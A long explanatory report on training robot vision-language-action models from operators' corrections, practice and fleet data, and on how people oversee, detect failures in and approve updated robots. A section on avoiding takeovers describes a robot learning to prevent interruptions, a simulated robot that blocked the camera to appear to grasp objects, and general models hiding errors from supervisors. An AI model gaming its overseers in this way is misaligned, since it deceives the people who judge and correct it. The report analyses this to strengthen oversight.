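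Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, announced a method called RECAP in November 2025. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how they used RECAP to train a model also called π∗0.6. Amin and colleagues presented the work at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026.

RECAP does not rely on human corrections alone. A takeover disrupts the task, even experts make inconsistent corrections, and stepping in to prevent a spill does not teach the robot to work faster. Some mistakes also cause trouble only much later. Physical Intelligence's web page introducing the method, *π∗0.6* (2025), gives the example of a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine. If the robot grasps the portafilter at the wrong angle, it struggles to insert it several seconds later. An operator who takes over at that point corrects the insertion,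 but the robot keeps grasping the handle badly.

The robot first learns the task from demonstrations. RECAP then repeats four steps:

1. The robot practises. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator watches and takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A second network, called the value function, trains on all the attempts so far. It learns to estimate from the camera images how many steps remain until the task is done, and failed attempts count as very long ones.
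3. The software uses these estimates to label each of the robot's actions as positive or negative.
4. The whole model trains on everything, including the failures, with the label as an extra line of text in its input.

When the robot goes back to work, the software always sets that line to "Advantage: positive", so the model produces the kind of action that had this label in training.

The label depends on whether the robot made more progress than the time it spent. Over a stretch of N steps,

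advantage = estimated steps left before − estimated steps left after − N

Suppose the value function estimates that 300 steps remain, and 50 steps later it estimates that 200 remain. The robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50, so the advantage is +50. If the estimate had dropped only to 280, the advantage would be −30. Actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold, which the developers set for each task, get the positive label.

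RECAP labels all human corrections as positive, whatever the value function estimates. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes sense only if experts always correct well, so RECAP, like FlowDAgger, can learn an operator's clumsy habits.

Sirius discarded the robot's own movements just before a takeover. RECAP gives them ordinary labels and can keep them as examples of what not to do, provided the value function detects that progress has stalled. It may not always do so. If an operator frees a jammed plug and the attempt succeeds, the value function could learn that a jammed plug is a promising position.

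RECAP also avoids the difficulty that flow matching creates for reinforcement learning. It trains the model to reproduce recorded actions, as in ordinary imitation learning, and the label marks which ones were good and which were bad.

### What practice achieved, and what it took

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. On the two hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making a double espresso, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate compared with the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations. The gain therefore came from the practice and the corrections. Success rates were about 90% or higher on every task except varied laundry, which the team scored on button-up shirts because they are among the hardest items to fold. On T-shirts and shorts, two other reinforcement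 learning methods using the same data achieved fewer successes per hour than RECAP.

Physical Intelligence also ran the robots for long periods. One made espresso for 13 hours, and another assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. These runs are better evidence of practical use than a few dozen laboratory attempts, though they don't include a comparison with another method.

RECAP needed far more data than FlowDAgger. For the boxes, each of two rounds used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with an operator's corrections, compared with Rho's 15 supervised episodes per task. If every attempt had lasted the full ten minutes, one round would have taken 160 hours of robot time. The number of boxes per hour dropped after the first round and had doubled only after the second.

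The robot sometimes improved without corrections. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 unaided attempts raised successes per hour by 50%. In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position that often led it to fold the collar under. After two rounds of 600 attempts without corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. The experiments do not show how much the corrections contributed to the espresso and box results.

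Simpler tasks may need less practice. In *ExToken*, Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop on π0.5 with human corrections and only 20 attempts per task in each round. Success at folding clothes rose from 75% to 90% after two rounds, and at wiping a table from 70% to 90% after one. Each figure comes from 20 test attempts, so the gain in folding clothes is only three extra successes. The team then prompted the robot to try several distinct styles of movement found in the demonstrations, which raised success on both tasks to 95%. In simulation, training on the 512 most varied of 1,024 attempts worked about as well as training on all of them.

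After each round of RECAP, Amin and colleagues retrain the original pretrained model on all the task's data instead of continuing from the previous round's model. They found that this prevents the model from drifting over several rounds. It does not protect other skills, because each resulting model specializes in one task, and the team tested it only on that task.

Physical Intelligence later combined the specialists' skills in a single model. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) added the specialists' practice attempts to a general model's training data, with notes on each attempt's speed, its quality from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, the software prompts the model for the highest quality and no mistakes. Without further training on specific tasks, π0.7 performed about as well as the specialists at espresso, laundry and box assembly. It completed more items per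 hour than they did in varied laundry and box assembly. Leaving out either the practice attempts or the notes made it worse.

This is a promising way to address forgetting, but it requires all the original training data, so a factory that has only downloaded a model cannot use it.

### Pooling experience from many robots

A single robot encounters only the mistakes that occur at its own workstation. *SOP* (2026), from the robot maker AgiBot, describes a system in which ten two-armed robots trained one shared model while they restocked shelves, folded laundry and assembled boxes. After each attempt, the robot uploads its recording, including any corrections. A server trains the model continuously and sends out new weights, which usually arrive within seconds or tens of seconds. The robots switch to the new weights only between attempts.

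This comes closer than Rho's experiments to the continual learning that Microsoft promised on its labs page. It also avoids some of the delay of the pooled updates Kolobov described. In AgiBot's system, every task gets an equal share of the training, and at least 20% of each task's examples come from older demonstrations, so the server can update the model often without training only on the latest corrections.

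After three hours of training with HG-DAgger, success rates were 94% for restocking, 96% for laundry and 98% for boxes. RECAP did worse in the same system, especially at restocking, where the value function would have had to estimate progress with hundreds of different products.

Another experiment compared corrections with extra demonstrations. The success rate was about 57% at the start. Another 80 hours of demonstrations raised it to 61%, while three hours of practice with corrections raised it to 80%. The three hours are elapsed time, so if all four robots that AgiBot assigned to such tests took part, they worked for 12 hours in total, still much less than 80. The result supports the argument behind DAgger.

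AgiBot also varied the number of robots on the restocking task. The last column below is the number of robots multiplied by the time they took.

| Robots | Success after 180 minutes | Minutes to reach 80% success | Total robot-minutes to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 173.6 | 174 |
| 2 | 88.7% | 126.5 | 253 |
| 4 | 92.5% | 71.7 | 287 |

*SOP* calls this scaling nearly linear, but four robots were only 2.4 times as fast as one. The four also reached a higher success rate than one in the same time, perhaps because the model could not adapt to the quirks of a single workstation.

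### Adding a reward, and then removing the corrections

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), most of them at AgiBot, used 16 robots and added a reward given only at the end of a successful attempt. Four of the eight tasks, including brewing tea and mixing cocktails, take three to five minutes. A second network learned from these rewards to estimate which earlier actions had helped.

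That is hard with data from many robots, because the same action can lead to success in one recording and failure in another. The second network therefore predicts the range of likely outcomes instead of a single average, and the software uses more cautious estimates where the range is wide. On the long tasks, this raised the score after practice from 0.78 to 0.91.

The team also had to train a flow-matching model by reinforcement learning. Their software calculates how the finished movement should change to earn more reward, then converts that change into a training target for each step of the flow. Only the action expert is updated during practice, while the much larger vision-language part stays frozen.

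Each experiment lasted four hours and yielded about 60 hours of robot time. The table shows average scores out of 1. Scores on the long tasks include partial credit for each stage, so 0.91 does not mean the robot succeeded in 91% of attempts.

| Training | All eight tasks | Four long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| RECAP | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Reward-based training on recorded data | 0.88 | 0.79 |
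| The same, followed by practice | 0.95 | 0.91 |

HG-DAgger barely improved performance on the long tasks and scored slightly lower on the tea task than training on demonstrations alone. The two AgiBot projects suggest that corrections work well when the robot must handle many different objects, and that learning from reward works better when a task has many stages. Each team built its own version of RECAP, so neither project tested the method as Physical Intelligence runs it.

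*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) uses human corrections only for an initial period. After that, the model learns from the robots' own successes and never copies their failed movements. When an attempt fails, the software takes roughly the last three seconds and searches the successful attempts for passages with similar camera images and arm positions. It typically keeps the ten closest matches, adds a second on either side of each, and trains the model on those passages more often. If a robot fumbles a phone at the edge of its box, the model gets extra training on successful runs, perhaps by other robots, that passed through nearly the same position.

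The tests covered five tasks, with 120 attempts at each, on two robots that had supplied no training data. Average success was 36.3% after demonstrations, 81.0% after corrections on many robots and 97.3% after the robots had learned from their own successes. Six people who did the same tasks by teleoperation averaged about 81%. Corrections therefore brought the policies roughly to the human operators' level, as one would expect from imitation. Practice then took them well beyond it, which was possible because the software copies only the attempts that worked.

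The method depends on having many robots. Before practice, the policy succeeded in 79.2% of attempts at packing a phone and its accessories into a box. Practice with 96 robots raised this to 98.3%, and practice with 16 raised it to 86.7%, but practice with eight made the policy worse. With 16 robots and no search for matching passages, success dropped to 64.2%. A workshop with two robots could therefore make its policy worse by training on every successful recording.

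People still judged every attempt, put the objects back and watched for danger. During the 96-robot run, a fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average.

In the same experiments, HG-DAgger with only one robot could leave the policy worse on the three harder tasks than it had been after demonstrations. *Learning from Fleet Experience* suggests that the policy had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. This matters most to a company that corrects one robot and copies the result to others, since all the tests used robots other than the one corrected. FlowDAgger's frozen weights might limit the damage, but its published experiments did not test that.

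### Leaving less to correct

A model that makes fewer mistakes needs less correction. Xiaomi Robotics' *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 100,000 hours of recordings from homes, shops, factories and outdoor spaces. People made the recordings without a robot, by doing the tasks with handheld grippers that recorded their movements. The model then learned to control robot arms from robot data, including more than 7,200 hours that Xiaomi collected in real homes. Rho's single-robot training stage, by comparison, used 280 to 300 hours.

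Xiaomi reports that success in unfamiliar places rose steadily with the amount of pretraining data and the size of the model, with no sign of levelling off. The model also learned new tasks from fewer demonstrations than π0.5. With an average of under 10 hours of demonstrations per task, it succeeded in 75% of attempts at packing phones, refilling printers, loading laundry and packing boxes, compared with 40% for π0.5. With under 40 hours, the figures were 85% and 53%. Its success rate on the printer task fell from 70% to 60% with more data, but all the task results are multiples of ten, so there may have been only ten attempts at each, and the drop could easily be due to chance.

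Even at 85% success, about one attempt in seven fails, so more pretraining reduces the need for corrections but does not remove it. In AgiBot's experiments, three hours of corrections did not make up for missing pretraining either. Copies of a model that had trained on more data beforehand started with higher success rates and kept their lead after practice.

Customers usually get the benefits of better pretraining through a new model. In a statement on Physical Intelligence's website, a partner that uses robots to package online orders reports a significant improvement with each generation from π0 to π0.6. A partner's endorsement is weak evidence, but it describes a way to improve working robots without learning on site.

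If a FlowDAgger user switched to a new model, the existing latent policy would choose the wrong noise, because it was trained on the old frozen model. If the workshop has kept its recordings, it could run the corrections backwards through the new model and train a new latent policy. Otherwise, the operators would have to provide corrections again.

### Directing the robot in words

All the methods above change how the robot moves. When the robot can already make the necessary movements but chooses the wrong one, an instruction may be enough.

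Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task they had collected no robot data for. The single instruction was too complex for the model, but it could follow a person who gave instructions one step at a time, such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The researchers call this step-by-step guidance coaching. The coach needs no control device, and each instruction takes effect at once because the model doesn't have to be retrained.

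To make the coaching permanent, the team recorded the instructions and trained another copy of π0.7 to produce them from the camera images and the steps so far. This copy then gave the robot its instructions in place of the person. On five tasks, the robot did roughly as well alone as with a live coach, and nobody had driven it by hand for any of them.

Success rates were between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar tasks, compared with over 90% on many familiar ones. Words also convey precise movements poorly. Ai and colleagues point out that "open the fridge door" does not specify how to grasp the handle. They partly solve this with a second model that generates pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A picture can show where to grip a handle, but probably not that a plug is two millimetres too far to the left.

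A general AI model can correct a robot in place of a human coach. In September 2026, a team at the robotics company Galbot tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both controlling robots directly and working with robot models such as π0.5. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that Astra could correct the robot model's choice of target and move the gripper into a good position before the robot model took over. Together, the two models succeeded in 48% of attempts on a selection of simulated tasks from the RoboDojo benchmark. Astra had more trouble coordinating the fingers of a robot hand directly.

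Astra's speed is a serious limit. In one simulated test, 30 seconds of movement by a humanoid took 250 calls to Astra, averaging about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours in total. The simulator paused whenever Astra was computing. With a real robot, a 40-second delay would be acceptable when handling a stationary plug but too long to catch a falling glass.

*VICTR* (2026), a paper on robot models that learn from examples in their input, includes a pilot study with a real robot. In it, Astra wrote its own control program, then repeatedly looked at the scene and issued commands for one to three seconds of movement. The paper concludes that Astra already plans well, but that models trained specifically for robots still carry out physical actions better.

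Whether Astra learns from a correction depends on what the surrounding software saves. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tested whether Astra revises its actions during an attempt, with no change to its weights and no memory of earlier attempts. Under those conditions, it would have to rediscover the same mistake the next day. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) describes RoboICL, a system that adds a lasting memory of past interactions. *VICTR* suggests giving the model a record of its own attempts, marked as successes or failures. An operator could read and edit such a record, which is impossible with a change to 5 billion weights.

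### Choosing a method for the failure

The success rates of these methods cannot be used to rank them, because the robots, tasks and definitions of success all differ. Their practical differences are easier to compare.

| Method | What it learns from | What changes | Human time | When the change takes effect | Evidence on forgetting | Can it outdo its teacher? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowDAgger | Corrections and successful unaided runs | A small added network | 5 to 20 supervised episodes per task on real robots | After a short training session | Average on five other simulated tasks fell from 96% to 88% | Not by design, since it copies corrections |
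| RECAP | Outcomes, corrections and demonstrations | The whole model | Hundreds of labelled attempts per round in the main tests | After each round of retraining | Specialists tested only on their own tasks | Yes in principle, including in speed |
| Fleet training with corrections | Corrections, unaided runs and older demonstrations | The shared model | Three hours of supervising up to ten robots | Usually at one of the next attempts | Three kinds of task improved together; learning new skills without forgetting remains an open question | Not by copying corrections alone |
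| Fleet training with reward | Outcomes, corrections and older data | The action expert, during practice | Four hours of supervising 16 robots | During the same session | Eight tasks improved together; no results for others | Yes in principle |
| Fleet training on its own successes | Successful runs, chosen by matching them to failures | The shared model | Judging attempts, resetting objects and watching for danger | During the same session | A separate policy for each task | Yes, it beat human operators on all five tasks |
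| Larger pretraining | Recordings of people and robots | The whole model | A few hours to tens of hours of demonstrations per new task | When the new model arrives | No results given | Not by imitation alone |
| Coaching by a person | Step-by-step instructions | Nothing at first, then a second model that gives the instructions | Talking the robot through the task | Immediately; lasting after training | The model that makes the movements stays the same | Did about as well alone as with the coach |
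| Direction by a general AI model | Camera images, results and any saved notes | Nothing, or only the saved notes | Little, apart from supervision | At the next call, which may take tens of seconds | The weights stay the same | Not yet clear |

FlowDAgger suits a robot that fails at one recognisable point and can almost make the right movement, such as one that keeps landing a plug on the rim of the same socket. If the robot always misses by the same small distance, an added adjustment like Residual-DAgger's may work better. If the right movement is far from anything the model produces, the developers will probably have to collect demonstrations and retrain the weights.

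A robot that works too slowly needs training with a reward, and so does one whose mistake comes long before the visible failure, as with the badly grasped portafilter. RECAP was designed for such cases in large models. HIL-SERL already works well for a single precise task that a small policy can handle, so a developer would need a good reason to train a 5-billion-parameter model through practice instead.

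Rare failures that vary from site to site call for data from a fleet, since a single robot may take months to encounter enough of them. When the robot picks up the wrong object or does the steps in the wrong order, giving it an instruction is the quickest fix to try and the easiest to undo. If the robot fails at almost everything in a new building, no operator has time to correct every mistake, so its owner should first look for a better model or collect demonstrations there.

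## What the person at the controls can and cannot oversee

A takeover can stop a mistake while the robot is making it. If the software keeps the recording, the takeover also changes how the robot behaves after the next round of training. A takeover that stops a mistake can still be a poor training example. If an operator catches a glass just before it falls, the recording shows how to save a slipping glass but not how to grip one properly.

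In some ways, learning from corrections strengthens human oversight. The operator can shape the robot's behaviour without writing a rule or designing a reward. The operator also fixes errors in the conditions where they occur, such as with that robot's worn gripper and in that room's lighting. If a robot does not learn from takeovers, its supervisor may have to free the same stuck plug every day.

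Learning from corrections during operation may weaken oversight because the supervisor has to notice trouble in time while the robot's behaviour keeps changing. An operator who knows that a robot tends to fail at the socket will watch the socket, but after an update the robot may fail somewhere else. For example, when Murray and colleagues used corrections to improve a simulated robot's hammering, it became much worse at pushing, which an operator correcting the hammering would have had no reason to expect.

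A robot can be stopped by means that don't depend on what it has learned. In the tests of Rho, an operator stayed within reach of an emergency stop, and separate control software limited the arms' movements and halted them if commands stopped arriving. Teaching a robot is more demanding than stopping it. Bagaria and colleagues write that this kind of learning needs "timely and consistent corrections", and people find it hard to be either timely or consistent.

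### How late people are

Attention fades when little happens. In a 1948 study, psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Rho's correction sessions probably involved less than ten minutes of robot movement per task, which is too short for fading attention to matter much. Monitoring a robot that works all day and fails twice is much closer to Mackworth's task.

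Even an attentive person needs time to react. The Sirius operator's two-second delay is 60 control steps at Rho's usual rate, during which a hand moving at 10 cm per second would travel 20 cm.

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, had people supervise simulated cars. The supervisors sometimes did not react in time, sometimes saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the car would recover, and sometimes took over too late to prevent a crash.

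The researchers used a simulated humanoid to measure how delay affects learning. A program acted as the expert because the humanoid's body is too hard for a person to control. They trained policies with HG-DAgger on three sets of corrections of equal size. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. Late corrections mostly show how to get out of serious trouble, so the policy learns less about avoiding it.

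To remedy this, Zhu and colleagues ask supervisors afterwards to rate how late they were, on a four-point scale from a minor mistake to a crash they could no longer prevent. A second network uses the answers to estimate which earlier actions were to blame. On a simulated motorway, this reduced the share of runs that ended in a crash or off the road from 85% to 34%, or to 58% with less accurate labels. At a simulated intersection, the method reduced crashes only slightly and did not help the car complete more turns. It also relies on supervisors to admit their own inattention, which they may be reluctant to do if an employer reads the answers.

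Taking over too early can make a correction less useful for teaching. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six takeover times on a simulated drawer task, with a scripted expert and the same total amount of expert movement each time. The retrained policy succeeded in 42% of attempts when the expert took over at the start, and in 78% when it took over at step 80. With the early takeovers, much of the training data covered movements the robot could already make. A supervisor therefore faces a conflict between stepping in early to prevent harm and waiting until just before the difficult part, when the most useful recording begins.

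People also respond to particular signs of trouble. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people using a SpaceMouse to correct a simulated arm on three tasks, for about 200,000 steps in total. The participants tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while, and much less in response to a single bad movement. A rule based on stalled progress predicted 61% of the interventions in held-out data, but only 18% of its predictions were right, so much of the timing remained unexplained. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) similarly reports that novices supervising a robot as it explored a building relied on clear signs, such as the robot stopping. These signs are absent when a robot puts the wrong part in a box without slowing down.

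Showing the operator what the robot is about to do might help. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes a system that displays the predicted path of the robot's hand, so a person can take over before it makes a mistake. The policy keeps making predictions during the takeover, and the software pairs them with what the person did instead. The robot can then learn which movements to avoid as well as which to copy. But a one-second action chunk like Rho's would give less warning than the two seconds the Sirius operator needed, so the robot might have to slow down or pause.

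### How good the corrections are

The participants in the *Q-OIL* study already knew how to operate a robot remotely, but many of their corrections were poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated how long the task would take after each movement, compared with the best movement available at that moment. On average, it would take 3.2 times as long after a human correction and 1.9 times as long after a movement from a complete demonstration. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from finishing than when the person stepped in. The person's movement was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

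This is a harsh standard, because the estimates come from a policy that had practised each task extensively in the same simulator. The participants also had to judge distances from two camera views on a screen. Some corrections were reasonable but did not match the solution the robot was learning. For example, a person might grasp an object from the left while the robot was learning to grasp it from the right.

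These problems can affect any method that copies corrections, including FlowDAgger. Inconsistent corrections may partly cancel out, but a bias that all the operators share would not. For example, if one operator always corrects to the left and another to the right, the latent policy will learn starting noise somewhere between the two, and the robot may go back to roughly what it did before.

The handover can also disrupt the robot's movement. *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, treats takeovers as data of mixed quality. It cites research in which a mismatch at takeover made a robot's hand move abruptly and perform worse afterwards. A 3D mouse reduces this risk because the operator starts from the hand's current position.

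### Who may correct the robot

Corrections make up half of FlowDAgger's training, so each of five corrected episodes of similar length would supply about a tenth of it. This is part of why the method learns quickly, but it also gives one careless or hostile operator a lot of influence, whereas a single bad demonstration among 2,000 would have little effect.

The frozen model limits what an attacker could teach, but an ordinary movement can do harm in the wrong place. A few malicious corrections might teach a robot to open its gripper while holding a glass over a hard floor. Rho's filter for poor inversions would not catch this, because the model can already open a gripper well. Someone could also mark failed unaided runs as successes, which would put them in the other half of the training data. Neither Murray and colleagues nor Bagaria and colleagues report a test with deliberately bad corrections.

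Anyone near the robot should therefore be able to stop it, but the software should train only on takeovers by people who have shown they can do the task well through the control device. The software should also record who made each correction. If someone's corrections turn out to be bad, the developers can then delete them and train a new latent policy on the rest, which is much easier than removing their influence from a fully retrained model.

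### When the software calls for help

In *robot-gated* methods, software decides when to call a person, so nobody has to watch all the time. ThriftyDAgger, an early example from 2021, called for help when a situation was unfamiliar or success looked unlikely, while staying within a set limit on human help. Sirius-Fleet, the 2024 fleet version of Sirius, is another example.

Since 2025, researchers have built failure detectors for VLA models, many of which use signals from inside the model. *SAFE* (2025) describes one that can raise an alarm before a human reviewer would judge that the robot needs help. The detector does poorly when the robot seems to be making progress but runs out of time, a failure that is also hard for a person to spot.

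SAFE's detector needs recordings of failures to train on. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) does without them by combining two checks. The first measures how far the model's internal signals are from those produced by its training data. The second compares consecutive action chunks. If the robot plans a second of movement but carries out only the first half, the next plan overlaps with the unused half of the old one. If the overlapping parts keep differing, the robot is probably failing. An alarm sounds if either measurement exceeds its threshold.

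Seligmann and colleagues scored the detector on how many failures it found and how many of its alarms were correct, across all thresholds. It got a perfect 1.00 on a kitchen task with one VLA model, but only 0.63 on a cup task with π0.5. These scores help compare detectors, but a supervisor needs to know how many failures the chosen threshold will miss and how many false alarms it will cause.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* that most developers set a failure detector's threshold to limit false alarms and guarantee nothing about missed failures. Their own detector, VLA-TuG, limits both. On tasks it had not seen, the limit on false alarms held in 40% to 86% of the runs where the researchers had been able to set a guaranteed threshold, compared with 0% to 21% for the other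 detectors. The guarantee is least reliable in new situations, where a robot is also more likely to fail.

*MOON* (2026) reports error rates for a failure detector, though it was tested on simulated robots that follow spoken-style directions through buildings, with no human helper. On one benchmark, the detector missed 43.7% of failures and raised a false alarm in 13.0% of successful runs, although its designers aimed for 10%. On another, it missed about 54% of failures and raised a false alarm in 8.0% of successful runs. On the first benchmark, the typical alarm came 13 steps after the robot left its route.

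If a robot arm failed in 50 of 1,000 attempts, a detector with the first benchmark's error rates would catch 28 failures, miss 22 and raise about 124 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in five would be real. If the arm improved until it failed only 10 times in 1,000, about one alarm in 24 would be real. The supervisor would therefore have more reason to ignore the alarm as the robot improved, unless the developers reset the threshold.

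Zhao and colleagues' software adjusts its alarm threshold after each takeover. If the expert's first movement undoes the robot's last one, the next alarm comes earlier. If the policy would have made nearly the same movements as the expert, the next alarm comes later. This method led to the highest success rate after retraining in 13 of 15 simulated comparisons. But the expert was a program, and a fixed rule replaced a person's choice of when to step in, so the simulations do not show that software chooses better moments than people do.

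*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which presents another detector, recommends using it as one part of a larger safety system and not as a guarantee. This advice matters even more if operators rely on an alarm and stop watching the robot, because then nobody will see the failures the alarm misses.

### Whether a robot can learn to avoid takeovers

If takeovers affect what a robot learns, it might learn to prevent them. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong analysed this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn more reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person stops the robot and brings it in. The robot loses the reward for those trips, so it may learn to stay inside, even though fetching boxes is the more important job.

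Orseau and Armstrong call a learning system safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it.

Whether a system meets this condition can depend on a small detail of the algorithm. Suppose sorting earns 0.6, fetching a box earns 1, and a person turns the robot back on half its trips, which then earn 0. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value of going outside differently:

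- Sarsa uses the action that the robot actually takes next, including one that a person forces on it. Its estimate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is less than 0.6, so the robot stays inside.
- Q-learning uses the best action available next, whatever actually happens. Its estimate is 1, so the robot keeps going out.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, and that Sarsa can be made safely interruptible if it uses the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption. The proofs cover long-run behavior and require that interruptions leave the robot enough chances to explore.

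This protection does not help if the takeover itself carries a penalty, as in RLIF. Q-learning then trains the policy only to avoid takeovers, so the policy can earn a perfect score by making no mistakes or by making only mistakes that the supervisor does not notice.

This can happen without any intention to deceive. In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot that was meant to learn to grasp objects from people's judgements of its behaviour. Instead, it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. A small policy that fits a peg into a hole can probably obscure an error in only a few ways. A general model can do so in more ways, especially if one of the robot's two arms can block a camera's view of the other.

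*Q-OIL* gives the robot a bonus for takeovers, which creates the opposite risk. The robot could come to value situations in which it is failing, because they lead to a takeover. Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this with two estimates of future reward. The estimate that includes the bonus guides the robot's choice of movement, but only the one without it passes value back to earlier steps. When they used a single estimate in a simple grid world, the agent got stuck before reaching its goal.

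FlowDAgger only copies recorded movements, so it has neither a penalty nor a bonus. If an operator took over at step 100, RLIF would make the robot's choice at step 90 less likely in future, because it led to the takeover. FlowDAgger would add the operator's movements as examples to copy, but would not penalise the choice at step 90. The drawback is that the policy gets no reward for avoiding a takeover, so the robot does not learn to stay out of the situation that made the takeover necessary.

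Over many rounds, FlowDAgger could still preserve the kinds of error that people overlook, because it also trains on successful runs that nobody interrupted. If the robot scrapes the plug across the power strip but still inserts it, and the operator does not notice the scraping, the run counts as a success and the next policy copies the scraping. This effect is weaker and less worrying than RLIF's incentive, because the training repeats errors that have already happened and does not search for new ones that would go unnoticed.

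### What a falling takeover count means

Companies will be tempted to use the number of takeovers as a measure of progress, since the software records it anyway. But the count depends on how often the robot makes mistakes and also on how many of them the supervisor catches. In this invented example, the number of takeovers halves:

| | First month | Sixth month |
|---|---|---|
| Robot errors | 40 | 30 |
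| Share the supervisor catches | 90% | 60% |
| Takeovers | 36 | 18 |
| Errors nobody corrects | 4 | 12 |

The robot has improved by a quarter, but three times as many errors now go uncorrected. Some of these errors may end up in the training data as successful runs.

Supervisors may plausibly relax as a robot improves, but there is little evidence that they do. Zhu and colleagues assumed this in their experiments, raising the amount of error that supervisors should tolerate as the policy got better, but they did not measure whether people do this on their own. With robot-gated methods, the number of interventions can also fall simply because someone has raised the alarm threshold.

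A lower takeover count is more convincing alongside a test without human help. When Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a two-armed robot to put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket, *Q-OIL* needed 17 takeovers and a comparison method needed 36. The robot then worked alone and completed the task in 50% of 30 attempts with *Q-OIL* and in none with the other method, so the lower count did not come from a supervisor missing errors.

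Such a test measures the robot but not the supervisor. To check both, a second person could review a random sample of recordings in which nobody took over and count the errors. In the example above, a review of all such recordings would find 4 uncorrected errors in the first month and 12 in the sixth, showing the company that its supervisor was missing more of them.

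## Approving changes to a robot after installation: practice and law

A company that trains its robot on operators' corrections produces a new version of the policy, perhaps every few days, and somebody has to decide whether to deploy it. Bagaria and colleagues recommend updating a robot only under human supervision, with safeguards suited to the particular robot, limits on its workspace, and evaluation gates, which are tests an updated model must pass before deployment. They do not say how long the tests should be or what score should count as a pass.

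### What the safeguards catch

The real-robot tests of Rho relied on the operator's emergency stop and on control software separate from the model. For example, if the model output a hand position that would bend one of the FR3 Duo's joints too far, the software moved the target back to a position the arm could reach. A watchdog program halted the arms if commands stopped arriving. Each of these safeguards misses some kinds of failure.

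| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop and takeover | Any danger the operator notices in time | Danger that nobody notices, or that develops faster than a person can react |
| Joint, reach and movement limits | A command that would overbend a joint or send the hand out of the permitted area | A harmful movement inside that area |
| Gripper limits | A command outside the gripper's permitted range | Letting go of a glass at the wrong moment |
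| Watchdog | A crashed program or a cut cable | A wrong command that arrives on time |
| Bounded starting noise | Extreme noise that the model rarely met in training | A wrong movement that ordinary noise produces |
| Fixed checkpoint | Untested changes between one attempt and the next | Faults already present in that version |

Most of these safeguards limit how the robot moves but don't ensure that it does the right job. Suppose corrections accidentally teach a robot to put a battery in the compartment meant for a memory card. Its movements stay within the limits on speed and reach, so no automatic safeguard responds. An attentive operator might notice the mistake, but an approval gate catches it reliably only if it checks where the objects end up.

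Rho's scoring rules would suit such a gate. An attempt succeeded only if everything was in its proper place when the time ran out, so a plug that slid back out of the socket counted as a failure. An attempt that triggered a safety stop also failed. The team repeated an attempt only if an unrelated fault, such as a broken camera connection, spoiled it before the policy had really started. Without that last rule, someone eager to release a new version could explain away each failure.

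### How long a gate takes

To show with 95% confidence that a new version fails in fewer than 1% of attempts, a company needs 299 attempts in a row without a failure. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the chance of a run that long would be 0.99 to the power 299, or just under 5%. If the robot fails once, the company needs 473 attempts in total.

At 30 seconds each, 300 attempts take 2.5 hours of robot time, or five hours if a person needs another 30 seconds to put the objects back. The 15 corrected episodes that produced Rho's gains would have taken at most 7.5 minutes at the same length, so the test takes at least 20 times as long. A test of 30 attempts, the number in most of Rho's real-robot tests, would show only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%, even if every attempt succeeded.

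A strict gate also rejects many good versions. A robot with a 0.5% failure rate fails half as often as the company allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 attempts without a failure. The company may be tempted to retrain slightly and test again, but repeated testing lets bad versions through. If it tests 20 versions that each fail in 1% of attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

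Today's robots mostly cannot meet a 1% limit on failures. Even after corrections, Rho failed in 2 of 30 attempts to insert a plug from difficult positions. A more realistic approval test would check that the new version is no worse than the old one, both on the corrected task and on the robot's other work. But small differences take many attempts to detect. A conventional statistical test needs about 200 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success from 90% to 80%.

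The company can recover some of this time by testing the new version on useful work under close supervision and counting every human takeover as a failure. A factory that has to insert 300 plugs anyway loses little by using them as the test. The company can also rule out the worst versions in a simulator first.

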